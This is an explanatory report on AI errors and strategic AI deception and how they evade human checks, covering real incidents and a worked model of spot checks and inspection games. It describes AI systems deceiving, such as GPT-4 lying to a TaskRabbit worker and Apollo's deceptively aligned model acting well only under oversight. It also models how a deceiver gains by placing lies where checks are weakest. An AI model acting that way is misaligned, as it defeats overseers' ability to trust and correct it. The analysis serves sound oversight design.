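# Strategic AI deception and random AI error: which gets past human checks, and what difference it makes

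## How wrong AI output reaches a human decision, and what checks stand in the way

AI systems such as chatbots and search assistants now write many of the summaries, assessments and reports that people act on, and some of what they write is false. The system may have made a one-off error, or it may get the same question wrong every time. Its training may have rewarded answers that looked right to the people grading them. It may also be trying to make the reader believe something untrue. A reader may not be able to tell from a false statement which of these caused it, but the cause affects where false statements appear and how convincing they are, and therefore whether a human check catches them before somebody acts.

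### From output to harm

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes a false intelligence report that AI had helped to produce. The report circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, and said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

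Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account in more detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The story deserves some caution because all of CNN's sources are unnamed, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

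A wrong output normally has to get past a check before it shapes a decision, and it harms people only if the decision is carried out. In this case, the check that worked came after the decision, just in time to prevent harm. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that outsiders don't know what checks came earlier. There may have been no fixed procedure. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, intelligence experts quoted by CNN said that different parts of the government use different tools and standards, with no single set of rules for verifying what the tools produce.

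If the boarding had gone ahead, soldiers and officers would have done the damage. This is human-mediated harm, meaning harm done by people who act on a misleading AI output rather than by the AI itself. Even a system that can only write text can cause it.

A less dramatic but much better documented case involves British police. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, a panel that advises the city council on crowd safety at sports grounds, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety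 advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that a member of the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The result of that search passed through several people before it reached the advisory group. Cooke found that some of the report's material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. The group's chair had asked for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a House of Commons inquiry, concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" and that the advisory group did not challenge the evidence enough. Copilot had also supplied some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier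 Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Senior officers repeated these claims to the advisory group and then to the committee.

It is harder to say how much harm the AI output did. The ban damaged relations between the police and Birmingham's Jewish community, but the invented match cannot have caused the ban, because it first appeared eight days after the decision. Some of the Copilot material appeared earlier, in a letter that the force sent to the group's chair on 10 October, according to the Home Affairs Committee. Other falsehoods seem to have had purely human sources. For example, the report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000, but the Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the true number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever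 fits a view one already holds, so the AI's errors reached people who were already disposed to believe them.

### One invented match, four possible origins

Suppose that all anyone has is the sentence about West Ham, and that its origin is unknown.

A wrong output may be a random error, which varies from run to run and is equally likely whether or not anyone will check it. For example, an officer asks when Maccabi last played in the UK, and the assistant names a match against West Ham. When the officer asks again an hour later, it names another club or gives the right answer.

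The error may be systematic, meaning that the system repeats it whenever it is asked the same question, without any aim to mislead. Perhaps a fan site wrongly lists the match and the assistant's search always ranks that page first. Any officer who asks the question, in any force, will then read about the West Ham match.

A third possibility is an error selected for approval, which survives because training rewarded what looked right to the evaluator. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers. A rater with a minute to spare may well prefer an answer that includes an opponent, a competition and a date to an admission that the chatbot found nothing. Over many rounds, such ratings make confident, specific answers more common, including false ones. This involves no intent to deceive, since the raters wanted good answers and training adjusted the system towards whatever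 they rated highly.

The sentence may instead be strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. For example, the system might aim to have the officer find its answer useful, or to keep the fans out, and so supply a match that it has reason to think never happened.

The member of the force who spoke to Cooke called the claim "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a fluent AI statement with no basis in fact. The term fits a random slip, a repeated mistake and a product of approval training about equally well, so it rules out very little. In the case of the Chinese ship, TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed which material the chatbot misidentified, so an outsider cannot tell what kind of mistake it was. Nothing published about either case points to deception.

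### What makes a falsehood strategic

The definition of strategic deception comes, lightly reworded, from Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023). Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, defines it as "attempting to systematically cause a false belief in another entity" for the sake of some outcome. Two choices in this wording matter. An attempt counts even if it fails, so a lie that a reviewer catches is still strategic deception. And the definition refers to an outcome where older ones refer to intention, because Apollo thinks that an outcome is much easier to establish in practice than a state of mind. (It is still not easy, and proving that a particular output was deceptive remains a problem even for researchers with full access to the system.)

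Apollo Research distinguishes strategic deception from error by whether the deceiver acts in a "targeted, goal-directed rather than random manner". It treats this as a matter of degree, so more consistent and better planned deception is more strategic. A pathological liar who tells many people many unconnected lies does not qualify. Neither does a chatbot that flatters its users because its training data contained a lot of flattery, unless there is evidence that the flattery serves some goal. This second exclusion separates errors selected for approval from deception. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a system that has learned to give answers people approve of may write the same sentence as one that gives them in order to win approval.

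A system can meet the definition of deceptive even if it deceives only in some contexts and has no secret purpose that it carries from one conversation to the next. Apollo Research observes that AI models may lack a single coherent goal and may have preferences that become active only in some contexts. One of its examples is an AI whose goals overlap with its designers' goals in 80 per cent of cases. The AI is truthful in those cases and consistently deceives its designers in the other 20 per cent. Apollo calls it deceptively aligned in that 20 per cent of contexts, meaning that it uses strategic deception there to pursue goals its designers did not intend.

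The goal of strategic deception can be as small as finishing one task. Apollo also counts an incident in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a captcha, a test meant to keep automated programs out. The lie had no use once the task was over. So a system could write hundreds of honest reports and one deceptive one, because something in that one situation (a task it could not finish, a reviewer waiting for a result) made a false statement useful. A long record of honest work is therefore good evidence about the situations in that record but much weaker evidence about others.

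### Four checks and what each one assumes

People who rely on AI output rarely verify all of it. They use checks that take less effort, each of which depends on an assumption about what errors are like.

In a spot check, a reviewer fully verifies a sample of outputs and accepts the rest unread or lightly read. The sample lets the reviewer estimate the error rate in the rest. If three reports in a sample of a hundred are wrong, then roughly three in every hundred of the others are probably wrong too. This inference requires that errors occur independently of which outputs are sampled, as random errors do by definition. Spot checks also help with systematic errors, since a reviewer who finds one can search for the same mistake everywhere else. They can be effective against deception too, provided that the reviewer draws the sample at random and can establish whether each sampled output is true.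 A system that cannot predict the sample gains nothing by choosing where to lie. Choosing where to lie helps the system a good deal if reviewers have predictable habits, such as always verifying the headline figure and never the appendix, or if some of the sampled outputs cannot be verified.

In a consistency test, the user asks the system the same question several times, or asks related questions, and treats disagreement as a warning. If an assistant invents the West Ham match in one run out of five, four more runs will almost certainly include one that disagrees. The test relies on errors varying from run to run while correct answers stay the same. Systematic errors recur, so they pass the test. Errors that training reinforced because they won approval probably recur too. A deceptive system may also pass if it keeps to its story, though doing so across many differently worded questions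 takes some skill.

Most output gets at most a reading for plausibility, in which someone considers whether the text is coherent and fits what they already know. This works when wrong outputs look wrong. Much depends on the reader. An official who follows English football might have questioned the West Ham match, while one who does not would have seen a plausible opponent, competition and date. Presentation also matters. In the case of the Chinese ship, the second use of AI added no evidence, but it put the finding into the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting, as Ynetnews explains. Errors selected for approval exist because they have, in effect, already passed this check during training.

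Expert verification is the slow and expensive check, in which a person with the right skill goes back to the evidence and establishes whether the statement is true. Cooke's inspectors did this when they took the force's claims about Amsterdam to the Dutch police commanders and to official Dutch reports, and found several of them exaggerated or unfounded. The force had written that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river, but the Dutch account was that a single Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The origin of an error makes no difference to this kind of check, but there must be evidence independent of the AI, and the expert must have the time and access to use it. Otherwise the reviewer faces a hard-to-check output, one whose truth they cannot establish with the time, skill or information at hand. The same sentence can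 be easy for one reviewer to check and hard for another. A reviewer can look up a football fixture in a minute, but a claim about a ship's cargo, inferred from classified signals, may be impossible to check for anyone who is not on the ship.

### Placement and persuasion

A common worry about deceptive AI is that a small number of lies could do more damage than a much larger number of random errors. People who worry about this assume that random errors are scattered across everything a system writes, so many appear where somebody is looking and people tend to catch them. They also assume that deliberate falsehoods will appear where checks are weak and will read well.

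That argument makes two separate claims. One is about placement, meaning which outputs are false. A deceptive system could tell the truth where it expects verification and lie where it expects none. It could also choose to lie in the statements that will affect the decision, whereas a random error may well fall on a detail that matters to nobody. Apollo Research includes placement in its description of a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well when it perceives a lot of oversight and badly when it perceives little. That description alone is not evidence that any model does this or can judge the oversight correctly.

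The other claim is about how persuasive a false output is to a reviewer who does look at it. Two examples from Apollo Research show the difference between an error and a deception. In both, a user asks an AI to book a flight to Canada. In the first, the AI tries to do as asked but mistakenly clicks on the first thing with "Canada" in it, and books a flight from London to the United States with Air Canada. In the second, the AI has the goal of sending the user to Germany, books that flight, and apologises that there were no flights to Canada, although there were. Anyone who reads the destination can spot the error in the first case, but in the second the false explanation accounts for the wrong destination, so the user has no reason to look further.

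Whether a lie gets past human checks depends on where it is placed as well as how persuasive it is. An expert who checks the original documents can catch even a well-written lie, but a clumsy one can go unnoticed in a paragraph that nobody reads. Approval training produces persuasive errors without any intent to deceive. Something like placement can also arise by accident, because people turn to AI for exactly the questions they cannot easily answer themselves, which makes its honest mistakes hard to check.

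The worry that a deliberate lie will do more undetected harm than a random error could be wrong in two ways. First, human checks may be weaker than assumed. The invented West Ham match was very easy to check, yet it still got into a police report on a decision of national interest. If people miss errors like that, a carefully placed lie has less room to do more harm than a random error. Second, deceptive systems may be less capable than assumed. To place a lie well, a system has to know where the checks are weak, and it may guess wrong. Apollo Research expects that fooling designers who use targeted countermeasures takes more capability than fooling designers who use none. Lies that serve an outcome also tend to favor the same side, which gives an alert reviewer a pattern to notice that random errors don't. The selection factor, which is the expected undetected harm from one deliberately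 placed falsehood divided by the same figure for one random error, might be very large, close to one, or even below one.

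## A worked example: 1,000 AI-written reports and too few checkers

### How much a clean sample proves

The selection factor depends on how often checks fail, and even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can only catch errors in the outputs they check. Suppose a fraction r of a system's outputs is wrong and this reviewer checks n of them, drawn at random. The chance that all n are sound is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − r)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the reviewer needs to check 59 outputs if 5 per cent are bad, 299 if 1 per cent are, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are. An office that checks 50 outputs a month would need a little over a month to reach that chance at the 5 per cent rate, and five years at the 0.1 per cent rate.

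By the statisticians' rule of three, if n checks find no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean checks, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that people who rely on such bounds to be cautious may achieve the opposite, and recommend combining the clean record with prior knowledge. Suppose a reviewer knows that the previous version of a system got one report in 200 wrong. If the new version is no better, 300 checks will still come back clean about 22 per cent of the time, so the reviewer should hesitate before concluding that it has improved.

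Real reviewers also miss things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls, or required procedures, and recognises a faulty one 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault in one audit is 8/20 × 0.8, or 0.32. Over three yearly audits it is 0.686, if the audits are independent. (A fault that the auditor doesn't know how to recognise will get through all three.) The same multiplication applies to AI output. If a reviewer recognises only one bad output in ten, noticing an error rate of 1 per cent takes about 3,000 checks, as many as a perfect reviewer would need to notice a rate of 0.1 per cent.

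AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the answer it actually gave was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

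This is much better than waiting for a failure to turn up, but the method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use. A system that lies only where it expects no check would violate that assumption. Other researchers search for rare behaviours directly instead of sampling at random. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such searches, uses behaviours such as profanity or switching languages. A program can recognise these by matching patterns in the text, but a false sentence in an otherwise good report has no such pattern.

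### The model

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports and there are too few people to check them properly. Most of the reports are routine. The checkers usually catch the errors in these, and acting on one they miss does little damage. A few reports are hard to check, and a mistake in one of those would do much more damage.

| | Routine reports | Hard-to-check reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 950 | 50 |
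| Stake (harm if somebody acts on a wrong report) | 1 | 20 |
| Detection (chance that checkers catch an error first) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected undetected harm per error | 0.1 | 18 |

These inputs are illustrative numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not data from a real office. Good figures for how well people detect problems are scarce, even where a lot depends on them. For example, Google DeepMind has published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) claiming that its models cannot scheme, or covertly pursue their own goals, well enough to do severe harm. Part of the argument is that people will oversee AI inside the company at least as well as they oversee human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated", and that commercial pressure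 favours weaker oversight.

Now suppose the system makes twenty random errors, an error rate of 2 per cent. Since 5 per cent of the reports are hard to check, on average nineteen errors fall on routine reports and one on a hard-to-check report. The nineteen routine errors do 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 units of undetected harm and the hard-to-check one does 18, for a total of 19.9 units. A second system makes no random errors but deliberately places two falsehoods, both in hard-to-check reports. These do 2 × 18 = 36 units of undetected harm, nearly twice as much as the twenty random errors.

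Dividing each total by the number of errors gives the expected harm per error, which is 19.9/20 = 0.995 units for a random error and 18 units for a placed falsehood. The selection factor is the ratio of the two, 18/0.995, or about 18.

Almost all of this factor comes from the rarity of hard reports. A random error is in a hard report one time in twenty, while a placed falsehood always is, so in this model the factor can never exceed 20, however bad the checking of hard reports becomes. If half of the 1,000 reports were hard to check, the factor would fall to about 2, but the twenty random errors would then do 181 units of harm. People who use AI mainly for questions they cannot answer themselves may be closer to this case, with a small selection factor and much undetected harm from ordinary mistakes.

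The factor also depends on the system knowing which reports are hard to check. If it puts the falsehood in a hard report half of the time and in a routine one otherwise, the expected harm per falsehood is 9.05 units and the factor is about 9. So even mediocre judgement about where the checks are weak greatly increases the harm a deceiver can expect to do. The factor drops below one only if the system picks hard reports less than one time in twenty, which is worse than chance.

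Real systems would probably produce a mixture of random errors and deliberate falsehoods. Let s be the share of errors that are deliberate, m the selection factor, and h the expected harm from a random error. The average expected harm per error in the mixture is (1 − s)h + smh, which equals h × (1 + s(m − 1)). The multiplier 1 + s(m − 1) is the mixture rule. It reaches 2 when s = 1/(m − 1), so with a selection factor of 18, the average harm doubles if about 6 per cent of the errors are deliberate. If a system makes the twenty random errors and also places the two falsehoods, the deliberate share is 2 in 22, or 9 per cent, and the average error does about two and a half times as much harm as a random one.

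### If the office withdraws the system after one caught error

Up to this point, when the checkers caught an error, it did no harm and everything else continued as before. A stricter office might stop using the system as soon as its checkers catch one false report, and ignore everything the system writes afterwards. (Whether people do react like this is an empirical question, on which invented citations in court filings provide some evidence.)

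This policy greatly reduces the harm from random errors. Suppose each error has a 0.05 probability of falling on a hard report, independently of the others. It then gets past the checkers with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. The first error does 0.995 units of expected harm. The second does harm only if the first got past, the third only if the first two did, and so on. The total expected harm is 0.995 × (1 + 0.14 + 0.14² + ...), or about 1.2 units instead of 19.9. It is this low because the checkers almost always catch one of the first few errors, and the office then avoids the rest.

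The policy achieves very little against the two placed falsehoods. The first does 0.9 × 20 = 18 units of expected harm. The second does harm only if the checkers missed both, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it adds 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 units. The total is about 34, compared with 36 without withdrawal. In 81 per cent of cases nobody notices either falsehood, and the office believes its AI system has a perfect record.

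Two lies now do about thirty times as much harm as twenty mistakes, but only if the deceptive system is very accurate when it isn't lying. Suppose it also makes the twenty random errors, with the lies and errors in random order. The checkers will usually catch an ordinary mistake before the system reaches its first lie. If they respond to that mistake, the expected harm from the two lies falls from 34 units to about 2. The same policy offers less protection as AI systems become more accurate, because they make fewer ordinary mistakes for checkers to catch.

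### What the result depends on

On average, one of the twenty random errors falls on a hard report, and that error accounts for 18 of the 19.9 units of harm from random errors. A lie in the same place would do exactly as much damage, so the model does not necessarily show that deception is the main danger. In about 36 per cent of batches of twenty random errors, none falls on a hard report, and in some, two or three do.

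Random errors can also do more harm than deliberate falsehoods if there are enough of them, even when few fall on hard reports. If the random error rate is 4 per cent instead of 2, there are forty errors. Thirty-eight fall on routine reports and do 3.8 units of harm, and two fall on hard ones and do 36. The total of 39.8 is more than the harm from the two deliberate falsehoods, as long as the office keeps using the system after it catches errors. The two harms are equal at a random error rate of about 3.6 per cent. Someone choosing between an honest system that is often wrong and an accurate one that might occasionally lie would need estimates of both rates, and of how people react when they catch a mistake.

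Better checking of hard reports reduces the harm from both kinds of error. If the detection rate for those reports rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the harm from the two falsehoods falls from 36 units to 20, and the harm from the twenty random errors falls from 19.9 to 11.9. The selection factor falls only from 18 to about 17. Because it compares the two kinds of error, it is a poor guide to how safe the office is.

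Persuasive writing adds proportionally little harm where checks are already weak. Suppose a deceptive system's persuasive writing lowers detection on hard reports from 0.1 to 0.05. The expected harm per falsehood rises only from 18 to 19, because checkers were already missing 90% of falsehoods, and it could not exceed 20 even if they missed all of them. Persuasion makes a larger proportional difference on routine reports. If it lowers detection there from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected harm per falsehood quadruples, from 0.1 to 0.4. That is still far less than the harm from a clumsy lie in a hard report, so a deceiver in this model would gain more by placing its lies in hard reports than by writing persuasively.

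Errors selected for approval could have this effect on routine reports without any deception. If all twenty errors are scattered at random but are persuasive enough to lower the detection rate for routine reports to 0.6, the nineteen routine errors do 7.6 units of harm instead of 1.9, and the total rises from 19.9 to 25.6. Two placed lies would increase the total by more.

The selection factor falls to 1 when stake × (1 − detection) is the same for every report. For example, if detection is 0.99 on hard reports and 0.8 on routine ones, an error does 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 units of expected harm in a hard report and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 in a routine one. A deceiver then gains nothing by choosing where to lie. The twenty random errors do 4 units of harm in total and the two falsehoods do 0.4. Checkers may not be able to reach 0.99, because the evidence needed to verify a hard report may not exist. In that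 case, the remaining option is to lower the stake by ensuring that nobody takes a drastic step based on that report alone.

### Checking against an opponent

An office that expects only random errors should divide its checking time differently from one that expects lies. If random errors occur in 2 per cent of reports, a small increase in detection prevents twenty times as much harm on a hard report as on a routine one, because the stake is twenty times as high. But if that increase takes forty times as many hours on a hard report, the office prevents twice as much harm per hour by checking routine reports. If a deceiver lies only in hard reports, time spent checking routine ones prevents no harm.

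Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a general form of this contrast in how to divide a limited budget between sites that need protection. Against chance, the defender should concentrate on the sites where money has the most effect. The best policy against an adversary is to spread the money to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both policies differ from what they describe as the common practice of dividing the budget in proportion. Financial auditors also direct more of their testing to where they think the risk is greatest.

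Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when governments wanted to know how to verify arms control agreements. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to detect violations by an inspectee who wants to avoid being caught. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which both sides act strategically.

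The central idea is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Predictable behaviour usually can't be part of one, because the inspectee will cheat where the inspector never checks, and the inspector will check where the inspectee always cheats. So both sides randomise, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain from switching.

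Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, solves a small example about ticket inspections on public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and inspecting one passenger costs €1.50. A passenger who buys a ticket pays €3. A passenger who doesn't pays €60 × p on average, where p is the chance of being inspected. The two amounts are equal when p = 3/60, or 5 per cent. If inspections were rarer, everybody would travel without a ticket. If they were more frequent, everybody would buy one, and the inspections would cost money without catching anyone.

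The company's inspection costs and fine revenue determine how many people cheat. Inspecting a passenger costs €1.50 and brings in €60 if the passenger has no ticket, so inspections break even when 1.50/60, or 2.5 per cent, of passengers cheat. In equilibrium, the company inspects 5 per cent of passengers, and 2.5 per cent of all passengers travel without a ticket. If the fare doubles, the company has to inspect twice as often, but the share of passengers who cheat stays the same. Cheating never disappears, because if it did, the company would have no reason to inspect anybody.

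Avenhaus compared this with figures from Munich. Inspections there were roughly as frequent as the theory recommends, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, rather than all of it. One explanation he offers is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time, so the inspections were not purely random. Spot checks that follow predictable habits have the same weakness. He adds that some passengers forget their monthly tickets, but that including these honest mistakes in the model does not change its results much.

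The threat of being caught deters only those who would lose something by being caught. In another of Avenhaus's models, the inspectee behaves legally if the expected sanction is larger than the expected gain. For hard reports, where the detection rate is 0.1, the sanction must therefore be more than nine times the gain from a successful lie. For routine reports, it only has to be more than one ninth of the gain. It isn't obvious what would count as a sanction for an AI system. A system whose only goal is to finish the present task may lose nothing if people stop using it afterwards.

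Developers can build a sanction into training instead. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models two AI systems, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for closer examination. The solver gets some extra reward for answers that are persuasive but wrong, as it can under approval training. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for the solver leads to less auditing but not to fewer wrong answers, because less auditing is needed to keep the solver indifferent between right and wrong answers. The rate of wrong answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, just as the rate of fare dodging depends on the cost of inspection.

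This equilibrium is not stable in training, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards for both systems as training proceeds. With a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced false answers on programming problems by up to 52 per cent relative to their best baselines. This is encouraging, but people can usually test whether a program works, and much of the trouble in the 1,000-report model comes from reports that nobody can test.

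*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses the timing of checks in a game where the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The first caught violation ends the game, much as the strict office withdraws its AI system. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the inspectee plans, which is useful because a reviewer rarely knows how many lies to expect. If a caught violator loses only the chance to continue, the best strategy is to inspect in each period with a probability equal to the number of inspections left divided by the number of periods left. This is the procedure for drawing a simple random sample one item at a time.

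So random spot checks are the right response to a strategic opponent if every period is equally important and an inspection always reveals a violation. Von Stengel also finds that an inspector does better by committing to this strategy in advance, because the inspectee then behaves legally for as long as inspections remain. An office could therefore announce how often it checks, as long as it keeps secret which reports it will check. But if stakes and detection differ as much as they do in the 1,000-report model, equal sampling leaves the hard reports as the obvious place to lie. Checkers then need to make stake × (1 − detection) more equal across reports.

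### Is a rare deceiver worse than a constant one?

A commenter on an online forum about AI safety has claimed that a model which secretly deceives 0.1 per cent of the time is riskier than one known to deceive all the time, because people can plan around a system that is consistently unreliable. The commenter also argues that a developer might consider 99.9 per cent honesty good enough for release, after which heavy use would make some deception practically certain.

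The arithmetic of spot checks supports the second reason. A model that deceives in a random 0.1 per cent of its outputs passes 300 perfect checks with probability 0.999^300, or 74 per cent. A model that deceives in every output would fail the first perfect check, and even if reviewers recognise only one deception in ten, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 29 checks. Yet the model that rarely deceives has a more than 99 per cent chance of doing so at least once over 5,000 outputs in use.

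The claim is much weaker if both models are already in use and nobody withdraws either. In 1,000 reports the rare deceiver tells one lie on average, which does 18 units of undetected harm if it is in a hard report. The constant deceiver lies in all of them and does 950 × 0.1 + 50 × 18 = 995 units. The commenter's comparison also depends heavily on the word "known", because an office that knew its system always deceived would not act on its reports.

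If the office withdraws the AI after the first lie it catches, the ranking reverses again. The office soon catches the constant deceiver, which does about 1.2 units of harm if the reports arrive in random order, while a single well-placed lie still does 18.

The commenter is therefore right about which model is more likely to be trusted, but the rarest deceiver isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Suppose an office puts a model into use only if it passes 300 perfect checks. For a model that deceives 0.1 per cent of the time, the expected number of lies per 1,000 reports is 0.74, after allowing for the chance that the model never gets into use. For a model that deceives 1 per cent of the time, the number is 0.49, because the checks stop most such models. The number peaks at about 1.2, for a model that deceives roughly once in 300 outputs. With 3,000 checks, the most dangerous rate would be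 about one in 3,000.

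## Invented citations in court filings and a government report

The worked example assumed that checkers catch nine out of ten errors in routine reports. Invented legal citations are a good test of that assumption, because few things an AI system writes are easier to check. A citation gives the name of a case, the court and the year, so anyone with access to a legal database can look it up in a minute or two.

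### From one brief to more than 2,000 cases

The first case to get wide publicity was *Mata v. Avianca*, in a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. His lawyers used ChatGPT to write a filing, and it cited court decisions that did not exist. According to the page *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find some of the cases. The court couldn't find them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. They supplied texts for all but one, having checked the cases by asking ChatGPT, the same system that had invented them, and got the answer that they "indeed exist".

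In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 for submitting the invented cases and then standing by them. They also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on one of the six fake opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. The harms Castel describes in *Mata v. Avianca* include the opponent's wasted time and money. He notes in a footnote that the lawyers who defended Mata's lawyers against the sanctions listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief. They soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

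Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of similar cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The database held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to a vendor's blog (Vaquill, 2026).

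Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by LawDistrict, which found that 60 per cent of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Of the 3,609 individual errors LawDistrict sorted, 53 per cent were fabricated citations, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20 per cent were false quotations.

Avianca's lawyers found the errors in *Mata*, and judges found them in other cases, but it is less clear who usually finds them. Opposing lawyers and judges both have reasons to check that most readers of AI output lack. A lawyer helps a client by discrediting the other side's brief, and a judge who relies on an invented precedent may have to explain it to a higher court.

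### The Deloitte report

No opposing lawyer checks the citations in a government report. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software the department uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

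Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show what was wrong with the report. Six footnotes cited a book about welfare administration that Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar, never wrote. Another cited a second book she never wrote, and one cited a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams. Three more cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. The report also falsely attributed two sentences to a federal judge, whose name it misspelt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

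Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later published. When the review was finished, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, for two publishing tasks, which were shortening a summary of the court case and completing and formatting the citations to fit a style guide. The client had agreed to using AI to analyse computer code, but these tasks were different. They also look clerical, which may be why nobody expected them to introduce new claims.

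The errors passed at least two checks. According to the letter, Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others, but in an apology Deloitte's chief executive admitted that appropriate review and oversight processes "were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The client made the second check. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", nine of which concerned broken links in footnotes, so somebody had tried the links. The invented books and articles had no links, so this check could not have exposed them. The published correspondence does not show how many people read the report.

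Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the problem and alerted the media, as Fortune (2025) reported. The department learned of it on 22 August, seven weeks after delivery, from a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist wrote again, this time about the invented quotation.

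Even when people looked for errors, they missed some. The department released a sheet on which someone had checked the references one by one. Five footnotes cited the same report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman and gave its number as 3 instead of 2. The checker flagged the mistake in three of the footnotes and marked the other two "Accurate". This is a trivial error and a tiny sample, but the checker knew that the report contained false references and was looking only for those.

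Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September. In a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary asks for the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract price. Deloitte had repaid it by October, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing.

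Deloitte and the department both maintain that the recommendations did not need to change. Rudge is less sure. According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, he has argued that the new version replaces single invented references with five or more real ones. The article infers that the original claims may not have been based on any particular evidence. If a writer can swap the source without changing the sentence, readers have reason to ask where the sentence came from. But the conclusions might still be right, since the review also drew on interviews, documents and an analysis of the software.

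In a comparable incident, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, apologised to the High Court in summer 2026 after two AI-invented cases appeared in two extradition appeals. The details here are second-hand, from GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by *The Guardian*. The newspaper found at least 25 cases of AI-invented material in the courts of England and Wales in 2026. Its journalists had to find them themselves because the government publishes no count.

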